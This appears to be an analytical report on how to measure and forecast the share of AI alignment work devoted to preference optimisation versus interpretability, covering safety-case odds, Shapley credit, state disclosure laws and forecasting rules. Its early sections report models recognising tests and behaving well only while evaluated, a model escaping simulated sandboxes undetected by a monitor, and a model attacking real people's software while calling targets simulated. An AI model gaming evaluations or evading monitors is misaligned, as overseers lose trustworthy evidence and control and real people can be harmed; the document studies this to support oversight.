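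METR's work on newer models has addressed a different question. METR assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, using its own tests and information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A favourable finding is evidence about the model's capabilities and only indirectly supports a claim about its goals.

### Awareness of being tested

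Suppose a fraction $a$ of flawed models recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, and one in ten of the others passes anyway. The factor for passed tests becomes

$$k = \frac{1}{a + 0.1(1-a)}$$

With no awareness, the factor is 10. If four in nine flawed models recognise the tests and behave well enough to pass, it falls to 2, as in the weak-tests column above. If all of them do, it is 1, and reviewers learn nothing from a pass. Awareness among flawed models is what matters, since they have the most to hide. Mowshowitz makes this point in response to Anthropic's view that awareness only partly undermines its assessment, arguing that awareness undermines the tests much more if a model is dangerously misaligned.

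In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated that evaluators were reading it.

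The 96% is not an estimate of $a$, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in Claude's constitution. But the figure does mean that reviewers can no longer assume the model believed the test was real work.

What a model writes is also an unreliable measure of whether it knows it is being tested. According to the system card summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and their phrasing than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model can also be aware of a test without showing it in its text, as Opus 4.6 sometimes was.

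Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Reviewers would need such an estimate to decide whether a pass should divide the odds by 10 or by 2.

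AISI's results also bear on covert capabilities, the assumption behind much of the August report. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This version had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some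 faster than expected.

Regulation may require companies to allow for this. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for testing methods that minimise the risk of deception by the model, and for safety margins when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. A company with a risk limit of 1% might then have to aim for 0.5%.

A failed test can still count as important evidence in a safety case even if the model thought it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would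 harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment regardless of what the model wrote about simulations.

### Training as the thing under judgement

Preference optimisation appears in a safety case mostly as the thing that reviewers judge. In the odds example, it affects the risk before reviewers see any evidence. If better training halves the chance of a dangerous flaw from 10% to 5%, strong tests and an audit leave a risk of 0.18% instead of 0.37%. The tests and the audit divide the odds by the same factors as before, so someone who counted only the evidence would give preference optimisation no credit for the improvement.

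Reviewers need evidence for the better starting odds, and training records can provide it. Anthropic's February report describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or similar goals. No environment scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a few. Relying on these scores means assuming that an earlier model from the same company is a competent and honest judge.

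Tests can also carry less weight if the model was trained on similar questions. Anthropic reports that it used none of the assessment's data or specific test scenarios in training, and no training data for the most serious forms of sabotage it tested. Mowshowitz replies that the effect can be subtler, because people who know what they will measure tend to influence the result.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference. Improved training would make a flaw less likely, while greater awareness would make the passed tests less informative. Repeating the tests with steering that suppresses this awareness could help separate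 the two explanations. If the newer models still behaved better, the case for the training would be stronger.

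## Share: possible definitions and how to measure each

Researchers, chips and test results come in different units, so a developer can't simply add them up to find out how much of its alignment work is preference optimisation. It first has to choose a total $X$, such as a year's spending. If $x_k$ is the part of that total that goes to technique $k$, then

$$\text{share of } k = \frac{x_k}{X}$$

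Shares add up to 100% only if every unit of the total belongs to exactly one category, including a category for everything else.

"Dominates" also needs a definition. In the earlier example of a company with 100 units of compute, preference optimisation had 8 units and interpretability had 2. Preference optimisation had four times as much compute as interpretability but only 8% of the total. Someone who says that it dominates might mean that it has more than interpretability, more than any other method, or more than half of the total.

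Suppose a company spends \$200 million a year on production alignment. Its other methods are text filters, human review and behavioural testing.

| | Preference optimisation | Interpretability | Other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Salaries | \$20m | \$15m | \$15m | \$50m |
| Raters and labelled data | \$15m | \$1m | \$4m | \$20m |
| Research compute | \$60m | \$5m | \$15m | \$80m |
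| Inference compute | \$0 | \$1m | \$49m | \$50m |
| All spending | \$95m | \$22m | \$83m | \$200m |

Whether preference optimisation has a majority depends on the measure. It has 75% of the research compute and 75% of the spending on raters and labelled data, but 47.5% of all the money, 40% of the researchers and none of the inference compute.

### Money and researcher time

For money, the total is all spending on production alignment over a stated period, in dollars. The company needs accounts that assign salaries, payments to raters and chip costs to individual projects. Money is the only one of these measures that combines people and chips in one figure, but this requires the company to put a price on its chips. If customers would now pay twice what the company paid for its compute, the company could reasonably double the figures in both compute rows. Interpretability's share would then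 fall from 11% to 8.5%, although nobody's work had changed. A technique can also lose share by becoming cheaper, as in the earlier example of a monitor whose cost fell from 24% to 1% of serving.

For researcher time, the total is the person-months worked by everyone on production alignment. A staff list is the easiest source, but it records people's teams rather than their tasks. If 30 of the company's 100 production alignment staff are interpretability researchers, and 10 of those 30 spend half their time on reward models, interpretability's share is 30% by the staff list but 25% by a record of tasks.

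Anthropic has built such a record for another purpose, to estimate how much of its research AI does. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. A developer could use the same procedure to label tasks as preference optimisation or interpretability, but would need to weight them by length. Otherwise, fifty one-hour tests of a probe would count fifty times as much as a month spent on one reward model.

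### Research compute and inference compute

Research compute is easier to log than people's time. The total is the number of chip-hours used for research and development, converted to a common unit such as hours on one standard chip. Outsiders can estimate the total but not how much goes to each technique. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large developers use for research and inference. This differs from how much they own because some rent from cloud companies.

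The company also has to decide whether to count idle chips and chips that serve customers in the total. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, research without capability benefits gets 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute (4 out of 68).

Labels are the main source of error. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method of logging and sorting jobs would not withstand companies that try to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the category that would contain most interpretability research, which is 4%. They also suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects without capability benefits, drawn at random in proportion to compute. Such a sample would estimate interpretability's share only roughly. If the true figure within that category were 20%, the sample's 95% margin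 of error would be about 14 percentage points.

Measuring share by research compute also understates work that needs few chips. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute, but cautioned that this percentage does not represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model (IT之家).

For inference compute, the total could be all the computing used to serve customers or only the part that runs protections. If the example company spends \$1 billion on serving its model, the probe's \$1 million is 0.1% of the larger total and 2% of the smaller. To measure the probe's share, the company needs serving logs that separate the probe's operations from the model's. The company could also count part of the cost of computing the activations the probe reads, which would raise the probe's share considerably. But the model computes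 those activations anyway, so the cost added by the probe is the better figure for deciding whether to run it.

Preference optimisation gets 0% on this measure however well it works. That figure is correct as a running cost, but it does not measure importance.

### Coverage does not add up to 100%

Coverage is the fraction of traffic, training runs or release decisions to which a developer applies a tool. Coverage figures can add up to more than 100% because several tools can apply to the same conversation. For example, if a company uses a preference-trained model in all its conversations, screens 80% of them with a probe and runs a text classifier on 5%, the total is 185%.

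The company could divide each figure by 185 to make them add up to 100%, which would give preference training 54%. If it then added a keyword filter to every conversation, preference training would fall to 35% (100 out of 285), even though the company used it just as much. It is better to report the coverage figures separately.

To measure coverage, a developer needs logs of which tools ran on which conversations. These logs do not record whether a tool worked. The simple linear probe in Google DeepMind's tests missed nearly every attack in long prompts, but running it on every prompt would have counted as full coverage.

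Coverage can also differ widely between stages of one system. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, IT之家 reports. A separate monitor reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. If the real-time monitor checked every decision, its coverage was 100%, while human reviewers covered about 0.05% of the flagged transcripts. Neither percentage measures how much harm the monitors prevented, since some of what they flagged may have been harmless.

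### Claims in a safety case

A technique's share could also be the fraction of claims in a safety case that cite evidence from it. This measure has a similar problem to coverage. In its February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, Anthropic cited both interpretability and behavioural evidence for all three claims. Both would have a share of 100%, even though Anthropic called some of the interpretability work limited or exploratory.

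A better measure of weight is how much each step reduces the logarithm of the odds of a dangerous flaw. To calculate it, reviewers estimate how likely safe and flawed models are to pass each check. In the earlier example, strong tests divided the odds by 10 and an audit divided them by 3. Better training had lowered the initial chance of a flaw from 10% to 5%, which divides the odds by about 2.1. The logarithms of these factors are 2.30, 1.10 and 0.75, so the tests have 56% of the total weight, the audit 26% and the training 18%. Preference optimisation therefore gets some credit, although it supplies no evidence of its own.

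These shares add up to 100% because the three factors multiply. When the tests and the audit depended on the same assumption, they divided the odds by 5.3 and 2.5 separately but only by 7.7 together, which is less than the product of 13.2. The logarithms of the separate factors then add up to more than the logarithm of the joint factor, so someone has to decide which source loses credit for the overlap.

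### Contribution to risk reduction

The same difficulty arises when a company asks how much harm each tool prevents. Suppose a system with no protection has 100 incidents a year. Preference training alone leaves 10, a probe alone leaves 40, and both together leave 4, so together they prevent 96.

If the company already has preference training, adding the probe prevents 6 incidents (from 10 to 4). If it has nothing, adding the probe prevents 60. The two figures differ because the tools overlap. Assuming that each tool still stops the same incidents when the other is present:

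- preference training alone would stop 36 incidents that the probe would miss
- the probe alone would stop 6 that preference training would miss
- either would stop another 54
- neither stops the last 4

Nobody disputes these facts, but people could disagree about who should get credit for the 54.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide the credit. A tool's Shapley value is the number of additional incidents it prevents when the company adds it, averaged over every order in which the company could add the tools (two orders for two tools).

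| Order | Preference training prevents | The probe prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, then probe | 90 | 6 |
| Probe, then preference training | 36 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 63 | 33 |

Preference training gets 66% of the 96 prevented incidents and the probe gets 34%. The rule amounts to splitting the 54 overlapping incidents equally, so preference training gets credit for $36+27=63$ incidents and the probe for $6+27=33$.

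For any number of tools $n$, let $v(T)$ be the number of incidents that a set of tools $T$ prevents. The Shapley value of tool $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \not\ni k} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{k\}) - v(T)\big)$$

The sum runs over every set of tools that does not include $k$. The bracketed term is what $k$ adds to that set, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly those tools come before $k$.

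Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties: the credits add up to the total, two tools that always add the same amount get the same credit, a tool that never adds anything gets none, and a tool's credit for two kinds of harm together is the sum of its credit for each.

These are reasonable requirements for dividing credit, but they don't show that credit should be divided. Suppose the probe costs \$1 million a year and each incident does \$100,000 of damage. By the Shapley value, the probe prevents 33 incidents, or \$3.3 million of damage, and is well worth keeping. But if the company switched it off, only 6 more incidents would occur, doing \$600,000 of damage, so the company should use the figure of 6 when deciding whether to keep the probe. The figure of 60 would matter if the company were choosing a first protection for a model with no preference training, but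 no decision about a single tool in this example depends on the figure of 33.

The figures don't add up to the total of 96, whether each tool is added last or first. When added last, preference training prevents 36 and the probe prevents 6, which leaves 54 unassigned. The figures for tools added first add up to 150.

Several other rules do give 100%. A company could follow the order in which it really added the tools, which would give the probe 6% if it came second and 62.5% if it came first. It could also use logarithms. Preference training cuts incidents tenfold with or without the probe, and the probe cuts them by a factor of 2.5 with or without preference training. On that scale the order makes no difference, and the probe's share is

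$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 10 + \ln 2.5} \approx 28\%$$

This method still depends on the company's choice to measure proportional reductions rather than the incidents that victims experience, although it may look more objective because it needs no averaging over orders.

The Shapley value also works when tools reinforce each other. In the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, training and the monitor together cut hallucinations by 58 percentage points, about 17 of which appeared only when the two were combined. The Shapley value splits those 17 points equally, so training gets half of them plus the 10 points it achieved alone, for a total of 18.5 points, or 32% of the reduction. Training would get 17% if it were added first and 47% if it were added last.

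That experiment is unusual in providing all the numbers needed. To measure each tool's contribution, a developer has to test its system with neither tool, with each tool alone and with both. Large companies are unlikely to offer customers an unprotected model just for a comparison, so the data will have to come from tests, and real attackers may behave differently. Small samples also add error. If 10 of 100 test attacks succeed against a model with preference training alone, and 4 of another 100 succeed against a model that also has a probe, the probe's estimated contribution is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

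### Who gets credit for a joint product

A dispute of this kind arose in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors were probably more important in late 2025.

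The attribution matters in practice because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when progress is twice as fast as its earlier sustained rate and AI, rather than more compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

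METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's reply concerned the compute used to run experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Labour and compute then produce the faster progress together.

Tadepalli divides it by output elasticities. An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. In the formula from the earlier discussion of research budgets, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, so the elasticities are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI multiplies effective labour by $K$ and the company multiplies its research compute by $K$ as well, then

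$$\ln(\text{speed-up}) = 0.55\ln K + 0.45\ln K$$

According to an AI-written summary, Barlark's post *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) attributes 55% of the speed-up to labour and 45% to compute, then applies that split to METR's 80%, which gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

If $K$ is 4, progress becomes four times as fast, a gain of three times the old pace. The extra labour contributes 38% of that gain if it is added before the extra compute and 71% if it is added after. Its Shapley share is 55%, close to the elasticity. Labour's share is larger when it is added last, unlike the probe's, because labour and compute make each other more valuable.

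The elasticities are guesses. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the source of the formula, exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, are also somewhat plausible. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then be 56% or 24% instead of 44%.

The reply also assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute as fast as AI expanded its labour. If compute grew only by $K^\theta$, labour's part of the joint product would be

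$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45\,\theta}$$

This is 55% with $\theta = 1$, 71% with $\theta = 0.5$, and 80% with $\theta$ at about 0.31. Barlark reports that Tadepalli finds such a slow adjustment hard to believe after a full year, given how closely AI companies watch their compute. But Tadepalli concedes that compute probably gets more expensive as a company uses more of it, which would give AI more of the credit.

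METR and Tadepalli may agree about what happened and differ only on how to credit AI for it. Anthropic might have added research compute because AI had made it more useful. AI then gets credit for the effect of the extra chips if the question is how fast progress would have been without AI, but not if the question is what AI would have achieved with the old number of chips. According to Barlark, Tadepalli offers this as a charitable reading of the 80%. Cotra notes that outsiders can't check which question METR had in mind because Anthropic redacted its reasons for the attribution.

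Probes raise the same question. Suppose a classifier takes too much compute to run on all traffic, so a probe that takes little compute selects the most suspicious 5% for it to check. The probe could get credit for everything the classifier catches or only for its own contribution.

The split is unnecessary for some purposes. Tadepalli argues that a large role for compute favours rules that restrict research compute. A regulator considering such a rule can calculate its effect directly from the formula. With compute fixed, quadrupling labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, rather than 4 times, whether AI's share is 80% or 44%.

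The total is also uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica). At 1.1 times, 80% of the acceleration is 8% of the old pace, and at 2.9 times it is 152%. METR had unusually good access, including data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, scores for unreleased models, and staff interviews (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Even so, it found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Someone trying to divide the credit for safety between preference optimisation and interpretability would probably have less evidence.

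### Rules for hybrids

A training run that uses a probe as its judge fits the definitions of both preference optimisation and interpretability. Suppose the example company spends \$20 million of its \$95 million for preference optimisation on such runs, including \$1 million on the probes themselves.

| Rule | Preference optimisation's share of money | Interpretability's share of money |
|---|---|---|
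| By job: the runs train the model | 47.5% | 11% |
| By signal: the reward comes from activations | 37.5% | 21% |
| By component: only the probes count as interpretability | 47% | 11.5% |

Classifying by component is the best rule for costs, because it tracks spending on chips and salaries. It doesn't work for contribution, because the runs depend on the probes for their reward and the reward has no effect without the runs. In such cases the company should put the whole \$20 million in a separate "joint" category and report each field's share as a range. Preference optimisation then has between 37.5% and 47.5% of the money and interpretability between 11% and 21%. The ranges don't overlap, so preference optimisation receives more money however one classifies the runs. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure similarly marks separately the 2% of compute that both serves customers and produces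 training material.

The weights in an ensemble don't measure each component's share of the credit, because they depend on the scale of the scores. Anthropic's filter against weapons requests gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe's score and 0.45 to the classifier's. If the engineers had recorded the probe's scores on a scale half as wide, they would have had to double its weight to get the same decisions.

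How credit is divided within an ensemble depends on how one groups the tools. If the company from the incident example adds a text classifier that stops exactly the same incidents as the probe, the system still prevents 96 incidents.

| Grouping | Preference training | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | 63 | 33 | – |
| Three separate tools | 54 | 21 | 21 |
| Training against monitoring, then an equal split within monitoring | 63 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

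Preference training is credited with 9 fewer incidents in the second row because the company bought a redundant classifier. The grouping in the last row is better for comparing training with runtime monitoring, since duplicating a monitor does not increase what monitoring achieves. There is no such natural grouping for comparing preference optimisation with interpretability, because the text classifier belongs to neither family. The company should report the results of both groupings.

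Some safety work also improves the product. Suppose the example company would still spend \$80 million on preference training if it cared only about sales. Preference optimisation gets 47.5% of the money when its full cost is counted. If we count only what the company spends beyond its commercial needs, preference optimisation gets \$15 million out of a new total of \$120 million, or 12.5%, and falls behind interpretability, which rises to 18%. If the company applied Dean and Larsen's stricter rule to dollars and excluded everything that improves capabilities at all, preference optimisation would probably drop to zero and interpretability would have about 21%.

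The full cost suits questions about production alignment, where the company's motive for using a method doesn't matter, and the extra cost suits questions about competition for safety money. Because the choice between them can reverse the ranking, a company should publish its rule before measuring anything and recalculate earlier years if it changes the rule.

### What each measure can show about dominance

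| Measure | Do the shares add up to 100%? | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, with a category for other methods | Which technique takes most of the budget | Which one the company uses most, since prices differ |
| Researcher time | Yes, with a category for other methods | Where people's effort goes | Work done by AI agents, or what the effort achieves |
| Research compute | Yes, with a category for other methods | Which technique uses the most chips during development | The importance of work that needs few chips |
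| Inference compute | Yes, with a category for other methods | Which runtime protection costs the most to run | The importance of preference training, which has almost no running cost |
| Coverage | No | How widely a developer applies each technique | Which technique matters more where several apply |
| Safety-case claims that cite a technique | No | How much of the argument mentions it | How far its evidence should change a reviewer's mind |
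| Weight in log odds | Yes, if the sources of evidence are independent | Which evidence lowers the estimated risk most | Whether the estimates behind it are right |
| Incidents prevented when added last | No | What the company would lose by dropping one technique | How to divide the credit for the whole reduction |
| Shapley value | Yes | How the credit divides if every order counts equally | Whether to keep, drop or expand a technique |

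## Forecasting questions about shares

The dispute began with the question of whether preference optimisation will still dominate production alignment in 2028. That question does not specify what total the share is taken from or what unit it is measured in. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about every company could still give different answers if one is thinking of research compute and the other of inference compute.

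Stating the total and the unit solves that problem, but a well-defined share may still not be worth forecasting.

### Three tests

1. The question resolves from evidence that will exist. Somebody has to publish the evidence by the deadline, and two careful readers should reach the same answer from it.
2. The answer would differ if developers moved resources between techniques. To check this, hold a company's budget fixed, suppose that it moves a tenth of its preference optimisation researchers and chips to interpretability, and work out whether the number changes.
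3. The answer informs a decision. Somebody would act differently depending on the answer, and forecasters are not already sure what it will be.

Suppose a foundation will pay for academic interpretability research only if companies spend less than 10% of their safety compute on interpretability. A forecast helps if plausible answers range from 3% to 30%. If everyone already expects between 2% and 6%, the foundation will make the grant whatever the exact figure, so the question fails the third test.

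A question that fails only the second test may still be worth asking, but its answer will not be evidence about competition between techniques.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have answered two related questions. *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covers papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2021 through 2026. At one point the median forecast from 75 people was about 6,970 papers, with a 50% chance of between 4,660 and 10,220. *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published* covers the ten years to 14 February 2031, and its median forecast from 49 people was about 14,400.

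Both questions pass the first test, since anyone can count papers, but they do badly on the second. They count interpretability papers together with other AI safety papers, so the total would not change if a researcher switched from safety work on reward models to work on circuits. Academics could also double the number of papers without any company running a probe in production.

### What developers have to disclose

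By the end of 2028, three state laws will require large AI developers to publish documents. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above \$500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations and the use of outside assessors. Its disclosure section, California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets this requirement.

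New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics, though developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them. Companies must also register, but the registration form in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

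Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. It also requires companies to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Source | What the public gets | Main limit for a question that closes at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use go to a state office |
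| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a yearly state report from January 2028 | The state report combines incidents and leaves out developers' names |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same kinds of document, plus redacted audit reports | The first audit reports may come out in 2029 |
| Voluntary reports | Whatever the company chooses to include | The company can change the contents |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish | Companies may redact the most useful figures |

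None of these disclosure rules requires a company to report how much it spends on each technique, how it divides its compute, or what fraction of its traffic a monitor covers. A company could satisfy the requirement on mitigations by writing that it uses classifiers, without saying whether they read the model's activations.

The laws could still make a figure that a company volunteers more trustworthy. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer carries out its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. In New York and Illinois, the penalty can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives auditors access to unredacted documents. If a framework promised that probes would screen all traffic, an auditor would have good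 reason to ask for the logs. But a cautious company might leave the figure out because of these rules.

A question about 2028 could close before any reports are published under the Illinois law. From 2028, a company must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the law sets no date for the first report. A company that hires its auditor in November could easily publish the following spring. The state's own first report is due by 1 January 2029, a day after the question closes.

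Redactions are slightly more informative than silence. Companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they have to describe what kind of information they remove and why, as far as they safely can. A reader may therefore learn that a coverage figure exists even if the company withholds it.

New York could ask for more, because its AI office may consider additional reporting requirements. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the governor had also raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that by mid-November the state had opened registration and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law. But the AI office is very new, so it is unlikely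 to begin by demanding accounts of spending on each alignment technique.

### Voluntary reports and embedded evaluators

Companies publish some things that no law requires. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) commits to releasing a system card with each new model family and a risk report every 3 to 6 months. At that rate, it will publish between four and eight risk reports over 2027 and 2028. In the research agenda of its institute for studying AI's effects, Anthropic also lists AI-driven research as one of four areas and says it wants to share as much as it can about how AI is changing its work.

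Forecasting questions about shares should resolve from computing or traffic logs where possible, rather than from surveys of how staff divide their time, because survey results can be poor evidence even when published. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section's conclusion was not adequately supported. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

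Anthropic and OpenAI both had outside evaluators embedded in the company in late 2026. They may see logs and budgets that the state laws don't require companies to disclose, but they may not be able to publish them, as METR found at Anthropic. The February risk report also relied heavily on private evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites. METR tried to indicate where such evidence informed its conclusions.

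An evaluator who isn't allowed to publish a probe's exact coverage might be allowed to confirm that it is above half. This is one reason for question writers to ask about a threshold instead of an exact percentage. The resolution rules should then accept the evaluator's confirmation.

### Rules for three sample questions

The sample questions below concern Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each company gets its own answer. A combined share could change merely because another company started reporting. Suppose one company reports that interpretability used 20 of its 100 units of safety compute. If a second company then reports 20 of 400, the combined share falls from 20% to 8%, although neither company has changed how it allocates compute.

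The following rules apply to all three:

- The flagship is the model that the developer describes as its most capable on 1 October 2028, among those that any paying customer can use. If the description is unclear, it is the one with the highest price per output token.
- Evidence must come from the developer, a government or an outside evaluator with access to the developer's records. Reports that rely on anonymous sources do not count.
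- The evidence must be public by 31 December 2028. Corrections count until 31 January 2029.
- Two people resolve each question separately, and a third decides if they disagree.

### Probe coverage

*Will the developer report that probes screened at least half of its flagship's traffic in 2028?*

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier that reads the flagship's activations, adds at most 5% to the computing needed to serve the model, and can block an answer or send it for a further check |
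| Traffic | Input and output tokens in the developer's own apps and programming interface, over at least 28 consecutive days in 2028. If the developer reports only requests or conversations, those count instead |
| Vague wording | "All" and "most" count as at least half, but "many" does not |
| Hybrids | A cascade counts for all the traffic its probe reads, even if a text classifier makes the final decision. A probe used only in training does not count |
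| Nothing disclosed | The answer is no, and the resolvers record "not reported" as the reason |

The 5% limit would include the retrained final layer that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, but not a separate language model that reads activations.

Treating silence as a no means that the question is partly about disclosure:

$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{reports coverage}) \times P(\text{at least half} \mid \text{reports coverage})$$

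One forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that the company reports its coverage and an 80% chance that the figure, if reported, is at least half. Another might reverse the two numbers. Both would forecast a 24% chance that the company reports a figure of at least half, despite having very different views of what companies do. A companion question on whether the company will report any figure would show this difference.

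The alternative is to cancel the question if the company reports nothing, but then the companies that remain may be unrepresentative. Suppose half of all developers screen most of their traffic with probes. If 40% of those developers publish their figures, and only 10% of the others do, 80% of the published figures will be above half of traffic. A forecast of 80% that a developer screens most of its traffic would be right for companies that report but much too high for developers in general.

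A company that already screens all its traffic could change its answer from no to yes by adding a sentence to its system card. A company that screens nothing could also get to yes by running whichever probe needs the least compute on all its traffic. Even the simple linear probe that did badly on long prompts in Google DeepMind's tests would count, as long as it could trigger a check. The rules could also require a published detection rate, but fewer companies would then disclose enough to resolve the question.

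The question has a reasonable chance of passing the first test, since Anthropic has already described a production system in which a probe screens every exchange. It fails the second because probes and preference training barely compete for inference compute, so a company could go from no coverage to full coverage without taking a meaningful amount from preference training. The answer would still help engineers who maintain serving software decide, for example, whether to build in support for probes.

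### Interpretability's part of safety compute

*What percentage of its safety research compute in 2028 will the developer label as interpretability?*

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Total | All the research compute that the developer labels as safety, over at least 90 days in 2028. If several periods qualify, the longest counts |
| Unit | Hours on a standard chip, or dollars if the developer publishes only dollars |
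| Labels | The developer's own, as defined on 1 January 2028. If it changes them and does not publish figures under the old ones, the question is void |
| Hybrids | A job labelled both interpretability and something else counts half towards interpretability and once towards the total |
| Nothing disclosed | The question is void for that developer |

If a company reports 10 units of interpretability, 6 units of work with two labels (one of them interpretability) and 84 units of other safety research, the answer is 13%, because half of the two-label work counts as interpretability. If a company reports nothing, its share can't be counted as 0%, because that would be false for a company with an interpretability team.

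This question passes the second test. Suppose a company has 100 units of safety compute, of which 40 go to preference optimisation, 15 to interpretability and 45 to other work. If it moves a tenth of the 40 units to interpretability, the answer rises from 15% to 19%.

Relabelling can have a larger effect than the real change. If the company reclassifies its preference training as product work and removes all 40 units from the safety total, interpretability has 15 of 60 units, or 25%. Fixing the definitions in advance prevents this only if the company has already published them. Even with fixed definitions, staff might describe training a probe as monitoring one year and interpretability the next. The company could also publish figures for a quarter in which it happened to do little other safety research. The 90-day minimum limits this, but a full year would be better if enough companies reported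 one.

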